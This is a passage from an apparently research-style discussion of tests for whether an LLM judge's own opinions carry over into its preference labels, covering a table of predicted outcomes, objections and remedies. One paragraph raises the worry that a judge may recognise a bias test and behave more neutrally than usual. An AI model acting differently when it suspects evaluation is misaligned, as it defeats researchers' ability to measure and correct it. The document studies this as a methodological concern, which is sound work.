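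| Test | Full carry-over | Partial carry-over | No carry-over | Bias peculiar to judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance-matched pairs | Strongly favors its own survey side | Weakly favors its own survey side | Favors neither side | Favors one side, whatever its survey answers |
| Neutrality instruction | Preference remains | Preference shrinks or disappears | No change | Could remain or disappear |
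| Training on survey answers | Labels move as far as the survey ($\kappa$ near 1) | Labels move less ($\kappa$ between 0 and 1) | Labels don't move | Labels don't move, and the bias remains |
| Training on labels | Survey answers move as far | Survey answers move less | Survey answers don't move | Survey answers don't move |
| Students of judges with opposite opinions | Differ in the same direction as the judges | Differ slightly, or on some topics | Don't differ | May all shift the same way |

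Nie and colleagues' results look most like partial carry-over, though they concern moral verdicts rather than preference labels. The row for survey training best distinguishes the explanations. On stance-matched pairs alone, a bias that appears only in judging can look the same as carry-over if it favors the same side as the survey answers.

### Objections to these tests

Artificial pairs may exaggerate the role of stance, because real response pairs usually differ in quality and style as well. Results also depend on how the prompts are written. In one comparison on climate change, *Templated or fully synthetic?* reports an average lean of −1.63 with prompts built from templates and −0.39 with prompts written by a language model, where negative values mean leaning toward one particular side of the debate.

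One remedy is to measure how large a difference in quality is needed to offset the judge's preference for a stance. The researcher could gradually remove useful advice from the permissive reply until the judge chooses the two replies equally often. If removing half a sentence is enough, the judge's opinion will rarely change labels in ordinary data. If the judge still prefers the permissive reply after it has lost all its practical advice, the opinion will often change them. Röttger and colleagues' writing requests would also make more natural prompts than rewritten survey items.

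Models may also recognize the test. Two matched replies on opposite sides of a religious question look like an experiment on bias, and a judge might behave more neutrally than usual. This is a realistic worry because Törnberg and Schimmel's models usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was behind a survey question. Mixing the contested pairs with many ordinary ones would not hide them completely if the judge sees each pair separately. A better check is to ask a fresh copy of the judge what each prompt is for, and see whether the preference is weaker on the pairs it identifies as tests.

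The hardest objection is that people disagree about whether two replies are equal in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) acknowledged that researchers can't easily rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality. Stance is even harder to separate from quality, because a devout parent may consider "let him decide" bad advice, however well written it is. Requiring each side to favor its own reply by the same amount is a reasonable convention, but it treats the two views as equally valid, which would be a mistake for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

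Changing the judge's opinion avoids most of this problem, because both copies judge the same replies, which don't need to be equally good. But training on survey answers might create a link between opinion and label that the original judge never had. If the copies' labels diverge, the researcher knows that an opinion can move a label, but this might not hold for the judge developers use, which may have acquired its opinions in a different way.
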